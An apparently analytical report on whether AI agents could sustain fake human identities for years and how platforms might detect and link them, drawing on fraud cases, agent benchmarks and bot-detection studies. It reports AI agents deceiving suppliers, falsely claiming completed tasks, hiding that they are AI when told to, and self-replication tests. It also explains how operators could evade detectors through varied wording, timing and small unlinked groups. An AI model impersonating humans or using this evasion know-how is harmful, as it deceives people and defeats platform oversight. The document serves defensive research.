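Employers have a longer-running problem with North Korean programmers who pose as Americans to get remote jobs. These programmers generally use stolen identities rather than growing new ones. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes one operation that lasted several years and used the identities of at least 80 Americans. The workers got jobs at more than 100 US companies and brought in more than $5 million.

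A worker who steals an identity doesn't have to spend years building one. An employer who checks the name finds a real American with a real past, and the worker then adds to that past by doing the job. After a year or two, colleagues may be able to honestly recommend the worker. The earlier argument that thieves have to hurry applies less here, because a victim whose bank account is untouched may take a long time to notice that someone is working under their name.

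A fake employee also earns a salary, which pays for maintaining the identity. In this operation, 80 identities brought in $5 million, or roughly $62,500 each. Such a worker can profit without planning a final theft, just by being an adequate employee for as long as possible.

The workers couldn't provide a physical presence in the United States themselves. Companies normally send a new remote employee a laptop, so helpers in America received the laptops at home and let the workers control them over the internet. Prosecutors call such a home a "laptop farm". In an earlier case, Christina Chapman also filled in identity forms for the workers, according to Fortune (2025). A judge ordered her to pay $176,850, the amount she had charged for her help.

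The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme* reports that Oleksandr Didenko received a 60-month sentence for a scheme to steal Americans' identities and sell them to North Korean workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 US companies. Operations like this one needed a division of labour much like that of the New Jersey credit card ring, with some people obtaining identities, others providing addresses and others doing the visible work.

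AI could take over much of the visible work. The agents in AISI's tests could write code and correspond with strangers, which make up most of a remote programmer's job. One person with capable agents might then hold many jobs at once, which would raise the income from each stolen name. But somebody would still have to receive each laptop, so the delivery address ties the fake identity to a real place, even if the employer thinks of it only as somewhere to send equipment.

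Needing a physical address for the laptops is a weak safeguard, since helpers were evidently willing to rent theirs out, but it gives investigators someone to arrest. Two more Americans, Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, each received 18 months in prison for hosting laptops. Their separate schemes affected almost 70 companies and earned $1.2 million, as CyberScoop's *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reports. The Justice Department counted them as the seventh and eighth laptop hosts sentenced in five months. The two hosts in the larger operation received 108 and 92 months, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026). Because one home can hold laptops for many false employees, finding one host can also expose all of them.

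### How the false contributors came to light

| Case | Duration | Who did the work | Standing gained | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | 29 months | Unknown, probably people | Control over releases | A developer investigated slow logins |
| Kai Gritun | About two weeks | An AI agent, with an unknown amount of human direction | Accepted code in 22 projects | The agent described itself in an email |
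| AISI incident | 34.5 hours in the most serious run | An AI agent that nobody had told to deceive | None | An outsider recognised malware, and AISI noticed unusual network traffic |
| North Korean workers | Several years in the largest scheme described here | People, with helpers in the US | Paid jobs | Criminal investigations |

In the cases here, the false identities that lasted for years relied on people. Those that relied on AI agents lasted for days or weeks, possibly because agents can't yet maintain an identity for years or because, as with fake borrowers, capable agents haven't existed long enough.

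In the two cases involving malicious code, the attacker was discovered through the code. Jia Tan's record also contained small oddities, such as a contribution under a slightly different full name and another from an unusual email address. These are easy to spot in retrospect, but honest programmers make the same mistakes when they set up a new computer. Przymus and Durieux also point to changes in Jia Tan's apparent expertise and to the unusual amount of time spent on the project, but concede that an enthusiastic volunteer could look the same.

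A maintainer who studied Jia Tan's record at the end of 2023 would have found two years of useful work and no malicious code, because Jia Tan had not yet added any.

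## Can an agent stay the same person for years?

The AI-run identities described so far lasted a few months at most, and many lasted only days. Tests of agents' abilities give some idea of whether such identities could last longer. To maintain a fake identity, an agent has to remember what the persona has said and done, keep its style and biography consistent, be active at believable times, and handle money. It also has to recover from lockouts, pass identity checks, and carry on when the operator replaces the underlying model.

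### What time horizons measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. It gives agents more than a hundred software tasks and works out how long a human expert would need for each. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that METR expects the model to complete half the time.

By May 2026, the test had too few hard tasks. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR added longer tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks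 that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates.

The figures of a week and three years aren't directly comparable, because a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system is a long task in METR's sense, because each repair reveals new problems that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

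Upkeep falls between the two. Answering a forum post or paying a phone bill takes a few minutes, and agents can do much harder tasks. But each answer has to fit the earlier ones, so a thousand strangers couldn't write one answer each unless they first read up on the persona. If a two-page summary is enough to keep the answers consistent, three years of upkeep amounts to several thousand small tasks, each of a length agents have long been able to handle. If people often bring up small details from years back, upkeep is more like debugging.

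Reliability is a bigger worry than task length. A programmer can rerun an agent that fails, but someone running a persona can't take back a reply that people have read. METR also reports 80% time horizons, but not 99% ones, because measuring those would take many more tasks, all very short.

Agents also do worse at ordinary work than at benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the investor Ramez Naam (2026), compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's own data on work inside the two companies. It found that at 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the in-house horizons as 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. These figures describe technical work at AI companies, where failing means not finishing the job, but a persona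 can fail at many things, such as writing an interesting post, without giving itself away.

Skill with websites may matter more to a persona than skill with code. In a January note, METR (2026) reported that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when an agent had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models perceived images poorly. Many websites have to be operated this way. But the gap may not be an obstacle for long. If visual skills also double every 3.6 months, a model 40 times behind will reach today's programming horizon in about 19 months, and one 100 times behind will reach it in about two years.

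### Running a small business for a year

Business simulations more closely resemble the upkeep of a fake identity, because the agent has to make small decisions, write emails and pay bills over a long simulated period. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put models in charge of a simulated vending machine. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered stock sensibly and worked out that it sold more at weekends. In its shortest run, it couldn't stock the machine, looked for a support team that didn't exist, and announced that the business was closing. When it was still charged fees, it sent an email headed "EMERGENCY: Unauthorized Fees After Business Termination".

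Whether a false identity lasts may depend more on its agent's worst behavior than on its typical behavior. An invented shopkeeper who sent that email to real suppliers would have lost any trust he had earned over the previous months.

Newer models are much steadier. The second version of the test lasts a simulated year, starts each model with $500, and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, according to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs, which runs the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about four times as much, or $63,000. For keeping up an identity, that gap matters less than the fact that leading models now get through a simulated year with their businesses intact.

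The agents' final balances don't show whether they told consistent stories. Researchers have also built such tests around online shops and a supermarket. *AutoVend* (2026), which tests agents that run vending machines at several sites, similarly argues that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail in these tests.

In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models made a profit, with average balances between $9,235 and $14,428, and all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and disputed terms it had already agreed to, while GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. A human supplier who checked old emails would soon stop trusting them. An agent can therefore do well on this test while behaving in ways that would ruin a carefully built reputation.

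Some models also realise that the business isn't real. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th. It recognised the test and recalled details from the paper describing it. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it suspected a trick. It placed only small orders and so missed wholesale prices. Its low rank may reflect its suspicions more than its ability to run a business. A model that remembers a test's rules could also score better than it deserves.

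Andon Labs has since run a test with real money, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models invent businesses and compete to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 lost money. One that offered same-day funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing and had the smallest average loss, $89.

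That result suggests that false identities would struggle to earn enough to support themselves, although 77 hours is very little time for a new business to find customers. A synthetic borrower like Sam doesn't need customers, but he does need a bank account. The test didn't show whether an agent could open one, because Andon Labs gave every business a US bank account and a debit card.

### Remembering a life

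A language model doesn't remember earlier conversations by itself, so other software has to save the persona's past and add the relevant parts to the model's input each time. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six agents with this kind of memory for their study *Agents of Chaos*. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the program that Kai Gritun had contributed to. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own computer, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

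OpenClaw keeps an agent's character, instructions and information about its owner in text files, and inserts them into the model's input at every turn. A long-term memory file holds selected facts, and a daily log records events. The agent can search its notes. When a conversation grows too long for the model, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save anything important, then compresses the text.

An invented person could work the same way. One file would hold a birthplace, a job and a way of writing, and another would list everything the persona had claimed about itself. The commercial influence service that Anthropic exposed in 2025 kept records of this kind for its personas. Details in a written biography, such as a birthday, will be the same after three years, while a human working from memory could get them wrong.

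The weak points are saving the right facts and finding them again. Suppose the persona mentions in passing that her sister lives in Leeds. The agent has to realise that this is worth recording, and when somebody asks about her family two years later, it has to look up the note before answering. If it doesn't, it will probably invent a plausible answer, which may put the sister in Bristol or imply that the persona has no sister.

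Staying consistent also gets harder as a persona ages. Suppose a persona makes ten claims about its life each month. After a year it has made 120 claims, which form 7,140 pairs that could contradict each other. After three years it has made 360, which form 64,620 pairs, about nine times as many. Few readers will compare old posts with new ones, but a suspicious moderator can search all of the posts in an afternoon.

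Notes can also preserve mistakes. In several cases, Shapira and colleagues found that an agent had reported completing a task when it hadn't. If an agent records that the persona apologised to a colleague when no apology was sent, every later conversation will start from a false memory. OpenClaw agents can also rewrite the files that define who they are.

Other failures happened because agents didn't keep track of what they had done. The researchers told one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to messages it had already answered. They first asked it to devise a way of tracking its replies, then restricted it to unread mail. Getting the instruction right took several days. But an operator can copy such a fix to any number of agents once it is found, so it adds little work to maintaining each identity.

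An agent's account of itself can change in stranger ways. Anthropic had a version of Claude, called Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and at one point Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. An agent with a false persona could just as easily drift out of character. Anthropic has since upgraded the model, and one episode isn't enough to estimate how often such lapses happen.

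### Keeping regular hours and recovering from trouble

People expect an acquaintance to post at some times and sleep at others. OpenClaw can schedule an agent's activity in two ways. A "heartbeat" starts the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, or more than 52,000 times in three years. A scheduled task runs at a set time, such as 7 a.m. every day.

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* seldom set up their own schedules. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. Scheduled tasks often failed until a software update on 10 February, and before then a person usually had to notice the failure and restart the task. None of this would stop an operator willing to write the schedule. The timing would also have to be believable, with room for holidays, illnesses and reactions to the news. The researchers didn't test whether anybody could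 tell the agents' hours from a person's.

Losing access to an account is harder to plan for. One of the agents, Ash, agreed to keep a secret for a researcher who wasn't its owner, and the researcher then asked it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting messages, so after asking for confirmation it reset its email setup and lost access to its own mail. An agent that did this while running a fake identity might also lose several of that identity's other accounts, because many websites send password resets by email.

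The agents needed a lot of human help to open email accounts, an obstacle that also stopped Mythos 5 in one replay of the AISI incident. Hiring someone full-time to write a fake person's life is expensive, but an operator can deal with such problems fairly cheaply by paying for occasional help. If half an hour of help a month costs $10, it doubles the $10 upkeep assumed earlier for an agent-run identity. At a 3% closure rate, that lowers the expected profit from about $4,690 to $4,470.

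### Getting through the door

In September 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier published an email from "Tenner", a self-described AI agent, about the obstacles a newcomer faces (*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*). Tenner said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 without forging documents, defeating identity verification or claiming to be human when someone sincerely asked. It reported that identity verification blocked it "zero times in twenty hours".

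Other barriers stopped Tenner first. Several sites used captchas, puzzles meant to tell people from software. Others treated its network address as suspicious. One let it register but hid its posts from everyone else. A forum deleted a post because the account was less than a week old, and payment companies would have taken days to release any earnings.

Tenner never reached an identity check and had orders not to defeat one, so the email is no evidence that such checks are weak. The email may not be from an independent agent. When a reader suggested that a person was pretending to be one, Schneier replied "Possibly", though he thought the writing sounded like AI. If the story is true, two of the barriers worked only because Tenner was in a hurry. An operator who plans to wait three years can wait a week for an account to mature and a few days for a payment, but waiting alone doesn't overcome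 captchas or distrust of an address.

A second email in the same post described a survey of sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of discussion sites. Of 257 forms that called for a written answer, eight contained an instruction that a person would ignore but a language model might follow. The sender admitted that these traps work only on naive models.

The best-known test of whether agents can pass identity checks comes from AISI's *RepliBench* (2025), which measured skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet without permission. One task was to produce a selfie and a matching picture of a fake identity document that would fool a simple simulated KYC check. All seven models failed, and many drew crude identity cards out of basic shapes. However, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task.

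AISI expected results on the KYC task to improve substantially, because better image generators had come out after the test. Across 11 of the 20 kinds of task, the success rate rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Those combined figures don't show how the newer models did on the KYC task. The tasks were also simpler than their real equivalents, and a real bank might not allow ten attempts.

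An operator may not need an agent that can pass the check at account opening. The check happens once, and the operator can do it personally or buy an account that somebody else has verified. That raises the set-up cost but not the monthly upkeep. A bank could make the cost recur by repeating the check every year with a live camera.

The models in *RepliBench* also struggled to keep copies of themselves running, and they still did in summer 2025. This matters less for fake identities, because a persona's agent has an operator who pays for the server and restarts the agent after a crash, while a self-copying system has to hide from everyone who could switch it off.

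### When somebody asks "Are you an AI?"

Over three years, somebody will probably ask the persona whether it is human. To study how models respond, AISI asked 784 people from 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to a person, and collected 3,152 questions in five languages. Only 31% of people asked directly. Others asked about the speaker's life ("Are you married?"), suggested a video call, or requested something out of place, such as a cupcake recipe.

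AISI's *RealityTest* then put these questions to 17 text models and six speech models in realistic situations. When people asked directly, the text models admitted to being AI between 8% and 92% of the time. The wording of the question made more difference than the choice of model. Models were also less likely to admit to being AI in situations involving scams or fake dating profiles than in customer service.

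This honesty offers little protection against an operator who wants the model to hide that it is AI. Adding the sentence "Never say you are AI" to a model's instructions cut the disclosure rate to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus's rate fell from close to 90% to less than 5%.

Even these lower rates would be dangerous for a long-lived persona. If the model gives itself away 3% of the time, ten such questions carry a 26% chance of at least one admission. At a 27% rate, the chance is 96%. An operator would choose the model carefully and might have someone review the replies, as the Zurich researchers did on Reddit. Evasive answers are also risky, because a friend who has known the persona for a year may wonder why it avoided a simple question.

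The researchers also asked some questions after 20 extra turns of conversation. The effect varied with the model and the subject, and some models made steadily fewer admissions as the conversation went on. That drift would help an operator, but 20 turns is only one evening's chat.

### Changing the model underneath

A persona kept up for three years will probably outlast the model that wrote its first post. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its measurements in December 2025, and by September 2026 Andon Labs was testing Opus 5.5. The operator can move the persona's notes to a new model unchanged, but the persona's habits may change. According to AISI, GPT-4o admitted to being AI in 13% of interactions and GPT-5.1 in 86%. If an operator switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 without changing the instructions, the persona would admit to being AI much more often.

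A newer model can do worse at the same task. Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 on Vending-Bench 2, compared with $11,182 for Opus 5. A new model might also write longer sentences, make different jokes or refuse requests that the old one accepted. The persona's friends would then notice a change, much as they would if somebody had bought the account.

An operator can avoid the change by using an open-weight model, whose developer has released the files needed to run it. Nobody can withdraw a copy on the operator's own computer. According to estimates cited by AISI, the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025, so the agent would be only modestly less capable at first. But a model frozen in 2026 would have no information about later events unless the software supplied it, and by 2029 it might write noticeably worse than the AI tools everyone else was using.

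### How small slips add up

Suppose a persona has a 0.1% chance each day of making a slip that reveals it as false. Its chance of lasting three years (1,095 days) without such a slip is 0.999^1,095, or about 33%, so about two-thirds of such personas would give themselves away in that time.

| Chance of a revealing slip per day | Equivalent loss per month | Intact after one year | Intact after three years |
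|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 3% | About 1 in 60,000 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 69% | 33% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 96% | 90% |

The middle row matches the 3% monthly closure rate in the earlier example of a fake identity that yields $15,000. If platforms already close 3% of identities a month for other reasons, slips of this kind would raise the total to almost 6%. About 11% of identities would then last three years, and the expected profit with $10 upkeep would fall from $4,690 to about $1,420. The operator would still make money, but would need to start about three times as many identities for the same number to last three years.

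The calculation is too harsh because it assumes that every slip ends the persona. Real people forget what they have said, contradict themselves and post in the wrong window. If others notice a slip and hold it against the persona only one time in ten, the daily risk falls to 0.01%, and 90% of personas survive. A persona can also correct itself or blame a bad memory. Sam the borrower rarely speaks to anyone, so he has few chances to slip.

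It also assumes that every day is equally risky, which is probably wrong. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Slips may follow a similar pattern. Months of ordinary posts might carry almost no risk, while an invitation to meet for coffee exposes nearly every persona. In that case, survival would depend largely on the kind of site the persona uses. Someone on a dating site can't decline to meet for years, but a contributor to a software project can, as Jia Tan's case suggests.

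### What no evaluation has measured

None of these tests measured the rate of revealing slips, so the 0.1% figure is only an illustration. *Agents of Chaos* ran six agents for two weeks, or 84 agent-days. At a rate of 0.1% a day, a test that short would probably show no slips. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 persona-days without a slip, such as 100 personas for a month.

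A month-long test would still miss contradictions that build up over years. The business simulations cover a year, but both the time and the customers are simulated, and those customers can't discuss a friend with each other. *RealityTest* measured models' answers when questioned, not whether the person asking believed them. None of the tests replaced the model behind an established persona to see whether the persona's acquaintances noticed, or recorded how many minutes of human help each identity needed per month.

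The most realistic test would involve deceiving real people for years, and even the four-month Zurich experiment led to a formal warning. Researchers could instead recruit volunteers who know that some members of their community are AI agents, but those volunteers would look for mistakes that ordinary people might never notice.

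## Can many identities stay unlinked?

An agent that kept up one persona for years would give its operator one trusted identity. The operator would need many to defeat a history-based system, and each new one may share something with the others that a defender could notice.

### Will swarms escape detection?

In January 2026, *Science* published the article by Schroeder and colleagues on malicious AI swarms. In older networks of fake accounts, hundreds of accounts would post the same sentence or link within minutes. Independent people almost never do that, so platforms learned to look for suspicious similarity. An AI swarm can give every account its own face, slang and posting times while directing them all toward the same goal.

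Data support only part of this argument. Schroeder and colleagues cite studies in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by humans, and in which language models changed deep-seated beliefs. They also cite evidence that human-run campaigns have limits. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. But the claims about evasion are forecasts. They write that one adversary "could" run thousands of AI personas and that varied accounts "can circumvent" older detectors, but they don't report a test in which a swarm did so.

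In October, *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) partly tested whether many fake identities can stay unlinked. It hid AI-written campaigns among up to 195 real channels on Telegram, where a channel is a public feed that people subscribe to. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. Every day, each invented channel published ten ordinary posts in the voice of a real channel, plus one or four posts pushing a made-up story. The researchers scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random real one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

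A detector that looked for identical text scored perfectly against copied posts, but only 0.36 to 0.53 once each channel used its own wording. A detector for simultaneous posting fell from at least 0.95 to about 0.5 when the channels spread their posts over six hours. A detector that compared the meaning of posts scored 1.00 against every campaign with four story posts a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. It became unreliable only when the channels cut back to one vague story post a day. On average, at most one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious then belonged to the campaign.

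So the forecast is right about detectors built for copied text, which an operator can defeat with almost no effort. But when a swarm pushes one message, that message still links its accounts. Sleepers don't push any message, and fake borrowers never need to, so defenders need other kinds of links to find them.

### What false identities still share

In link analysis, analysts connect each account to its actions, then link any two accounts whose actions are unusually similar (*Beyond Disinformation*, 2026). The same method works with the phone numbers or payment cards that accounts use.

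The most familiar way to link accounts is by their devices and networks, because every agent has to connect from somewhere. Twitter probably caught many of the bots in the 2014 experiment because they registered from the same block of internet addresses. Platforms can see this information, but outside researchers usually can't, so published studies may underestimate what platforms can detect. However, some technical traces identify only the type of software, so matching them would also link an operator's accounts to those of many strangers. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents left nearly identical network traces, and *FP-Agent* (2026) found that three browsing agents could share a browser fingerprint.

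Better writing does less to hide a money trail than to hide other links between identities. Someone pays for the phone numbers and servers, and someone eventually collects the proceeds. In the New Jersey credit card case, investigators followed the money through the ring's bank accounts.

Timing can connect identities even if they never post together. They may all have registered in the same month, or all gone quiet when the operator's server failed. An operator can easily randomise when each identity posts, but may not think to vary how each one responds to an outage.

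Endorsements can also reveal that false identities are linked. The identities can vouch for one another freely but have to earn endorsements from outsiders, so they tend to have many ties within the group and few to anyone else.

Finally, the identities may all use the same language model, which could link them. *LLMpedia* (2026) had models write about the same subjects in the voices of different political personas, then compared how often the texts used common words such as "the" and "of". The similarity between personas was 0.96 to 0.98, where 1 means identical proportions. This is weak evidence on its own, because any two English texts use these words at similar rates. But *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that prose contains enough information to tell versions of a model apart.

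Using the same model is weak evidence that two accounts share an operator, since millions of honest people use the same few models. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) found instructions to a language model left in the text of articles from a pro-Russian campaign, along with repeated passages. Two accounts that leak the same private instruction probably have the same operator.

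### How well do detectors recognise AI-run accounts?

Defenders could first try to identify which accounts use AI, then look for links among them. The accuracy of AI detectors depends heavily on whether they were trained on output from the model the accounts use.

For *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated 505,159 social media posts on 11 controversial topics. A detector trained on posts from the model GPT-4o could tell them from human posts with 99.9% accuracy. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 2,000 real tweets. Accuracy fell to 71.6%, even with a detector trained on the fine-tuned model's posts. Ready-made detectors, which had seen no such posts, did no better than chance. Human readers were right 54% of the time. Fine-tuning cost between three cents and $26 per model, so almost any operator could afford it.

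Bots are easier to detect from a whole account than from a single post. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. Their best detector had an AUC of 0.97 on single messages from this collection. The best AUC fell to 0.72 on unfamiliar messages from Twitter bots that had accidentally revealed themselves. But when the researchers averaged the scores of all the messages from each account, their main detectors reached 0.94 to 0.99 on the same bots. Twenty messages per account were enough for about 0.97.

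This should worry a patient operator, because a persona with a three-year record will have posted far more than 20 messages. But the Twitter bots in this test used older models and were relatively easy to spot. Averaging over more posts also won't help a detector that does no better than chance on each one, as was the case for ready-made detectors against fine-tuned models.

Some higher figures come from easier tests. In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report accuracies of 98.46% and 97.50% on two collections of AI-driven bots, but they trained and tested the detector on accounts from the same collections. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that random sampling of this kind often inflates results, and recommends testing detectors on data from later periods and other platforms.

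Detectors that study behaviour have the same weakness. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and timing of 14 models as they used Wikipedia and Amazon, then trained a classifier to identify the model from these records. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, ranged from 45% for the hardest model on one task to 96% for the easiest on another. The classifier did little better than chance when different software connected the models to the browser. Training on data from both kinds of software restored most of its accuracy, and retraining also largely overcame random delays between clicks.

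*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) found that two detectors designed to sort visitors into humans and bots classified 35% and 39% of AI agents as human. Adding a third category, for agents, removed the error in a controlled test. This suggests that operators have an advantage mainly until defenders get examples of their methods. But recognising an agent doesn't show that its identity is false, because honest people also use agents to browse and shop.

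### Why a good detector mostly flags honest people

Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 100,000 (0.1%) are synthetic. Its detector catches 95% of the synthetic accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, so it flags 95,000 synthetic accounts and 999,000 honest ones. Fewer than 9% of the flagged accounts are synthetic, and closing every flagged account would remove more than ten honest accounts for every synthetic one.

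This problem is hard to see in research datasets because they contain so many fakes. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, trained a classifier on account age, follower counts and similar information for 2,432 Twitter accounts. On test accounts it hadn't seen, the classifier caught 88% of the bots and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the humans. Because 43% of the test accounts were bots, 95% of the accounts it flagged were bots. On the imaginary platform, the same error rates would produce about 3.4 million false alarms, and fewer than 3% of the flagged accounts would be synthetic.

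A platform could still ask a million people to solve a puzzle, but it couldn't reasonably ban them or have staff investigate each one. The assumption that it would catch 95% of synthetic accounts is also optimistic for well-behaved sleepers.

### Judging groups instead of single accounts

Now suppose the platform can sort its accounts into ten million groups of ten, where the members of each group share something such as a device or an office network. The 100,000 synthetic accounts make up 10,000 of these groups. The platform investigates a group only if the detector flags at least five of its members. If the detector's mistakes are independent, this rule will catch practically all the synthetic groups and probably no honest ones.

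Even a much weaker detector, one that catches only half of the synthetic accounts, becomes useful if the platform investigates any group with three flagged members. The platform will then investigate about 9,450 of the 10,000 synthetic groups and about 1,140 honest ones, so 89% of the groups it investigates will be synthetic.

The detector's mistakes won't be independent. Suppose one honest group in a thousand consists of people whom the detector tends to misjudge together, such as colleagues who all polish their posts with the same AI tool. Under the five-member rule, the platform would flag about 10,000 honest groups as well as the 10,000 synthetic ones. About half of the flagged groups would then be synthetic, which is far better than 9% but not enough to justify automatic bans.

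Real communities do produce such errors. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set their detector to find 80% of the channels in one quiet campaign, it also flagged 17% of the real channels. The rate was 30% for real channels devoted to "alternative geopolitics" but only 2% for Palestinian and Arab ones. Many of the wrongly flagged channels were probably repeating the same news agencies or state-aligned outlets. In a simulated version of Telegram, AI-run channels picked up the campaign's story from the invented channels, and the detector wrongly flagged some of them as members of the campaign.

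Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, studied 26 known influence operations mixed with ordinary accounts. In nearly every dataset, they could find a group of accounts that acted together more than chance would predict, but the group wasn't always the influence operation, so a tight cluster is weak evidence of one by itself. Their best single signal, two accounts reposting the same post close together in time, gave a median F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method. However, they gave their own method the number of accounts to look for, which a platform wouldn't know.

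Combining different kinds of link should make groups of accounts easier to detect. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) proposes a way to add up several weak similarities and test whether independent accounts could have produced them by chance. Iannucci and colleagues say that, in theory, four independent signals of equal strength should make a group detectable with links half as strong as a single signal would require. The gain in their real data was smaller, partly because members of an operation did different jobs. For example, some reposted while others replied.

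### Does time help the operator or the defender?

Age still makes an account look honest. In Katyal's data from 2017 and 2018, the human accounts averaged 6.6 years old and the bots 3.9. A classifier that used only account history had an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for one that used only text. Altering the bots' tweets to look more human weakened the text classifier but did not affect the history classifier. Katyal concludes that platforms should rely mainly on account history, but concedes that patiently built sleeper accounts "will defeat account-age features". This is a large exception, and following the advice would make old accounts more valuable to anyone prepared to grow them.

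But a long history also gives investigators more to search. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) warns people with lasting usernames that others can probably link their accounts, and that every detail they post raises the chance. The paper is about the privacy of real people, whose accounts reveal the same town or job. Invented people have no real town to reveal, so their accounts may be harder to link.

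*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a technique that searches an account's past posts for abrupt shifts in writing style, which may mean that someone has sold or automated the account. A grown identity could show such a shift when its operator replaces the underlying model. If fifty personas shift in the same week, the timing may also show that they have the same operator.

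The risk of accidentally linking identities also grows with each login. Suppose an operator runs 100 identities that each log in once a day for three years, or about 110,000 logins. If one login in 100,000 links two identities by mistake, such as by using the wrong internet connection, the operator has a 33% chance of never making such a mistake. If one in 10,000 does, the chance falls to about one in 57,000. Reliable software would probably make fewer mistakes than a tired person using several phones, but a bug could affect every identity at once.

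A platform that misses a mistake linking two accounts can still find it years later if it has kept the logs. The operator can be more careful from then on but can't change those logs. Once investigators have linked two accounts, they can also look for other things the two share, which may lead them to the operator's other accounts.

Platforms can reveal a lot about old accounts. In November 2025, X began displaying where each account was based, when it had joined and whether it had changed its username, according to Human Rights Watch's *X’s Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025). Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (2025) found that some prominent accounts that presented themselves as American Trump supporters were apparently run from abroad. An Ivanka Trump fan account with nearly a million followers was based in Nigeria, according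 to Michigan Public (2025). X later suspended the account, though it was unclear which rule it had broken.

The episode also showed the risks of this kind of search. Michigan Public noted that users can easily manipulate location data. Fortune (2025) reported that some users were falsely accusing Americans of running their accounts from overseas, and that one had faked screenshots as evidence. Human Rights Watch warned that the feature endangered genuine users. A platform that keeps detailed logs for longer to catch sleepers also accumulates more information about everyone else.

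A later search helps the lender only if it comes before the bust-out. After that, the lender has already lost the money, though better analysis may still help the police.

### Can operators keep their groups small?

Splitting the identities into small groups that share nothing is a statistically effective way to keep them unlinked. Under a rule given by Iannucci and colleagues, a standard, fast method can detect a group of k accounts among n only if the average link within the group is stronger than √n/(k − 1), measured in standard deviations above the average for unrelated accounts.

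For 100 linked accounts among 10,000, the required strength is about 1. If the operator splits them into ten unconnected groups of ten, it rises to about 11. It also rises with the size of the population, to about 10 for a group of 100 among a million accounts. The rule is an approximation. Defenders can also reduce the number of accounts they compare, for example by looking only at recent applicants for car loans. Small groups help hide weak similarities of style or timing, but not a shared bank account, which can connect two identities without any statistics.

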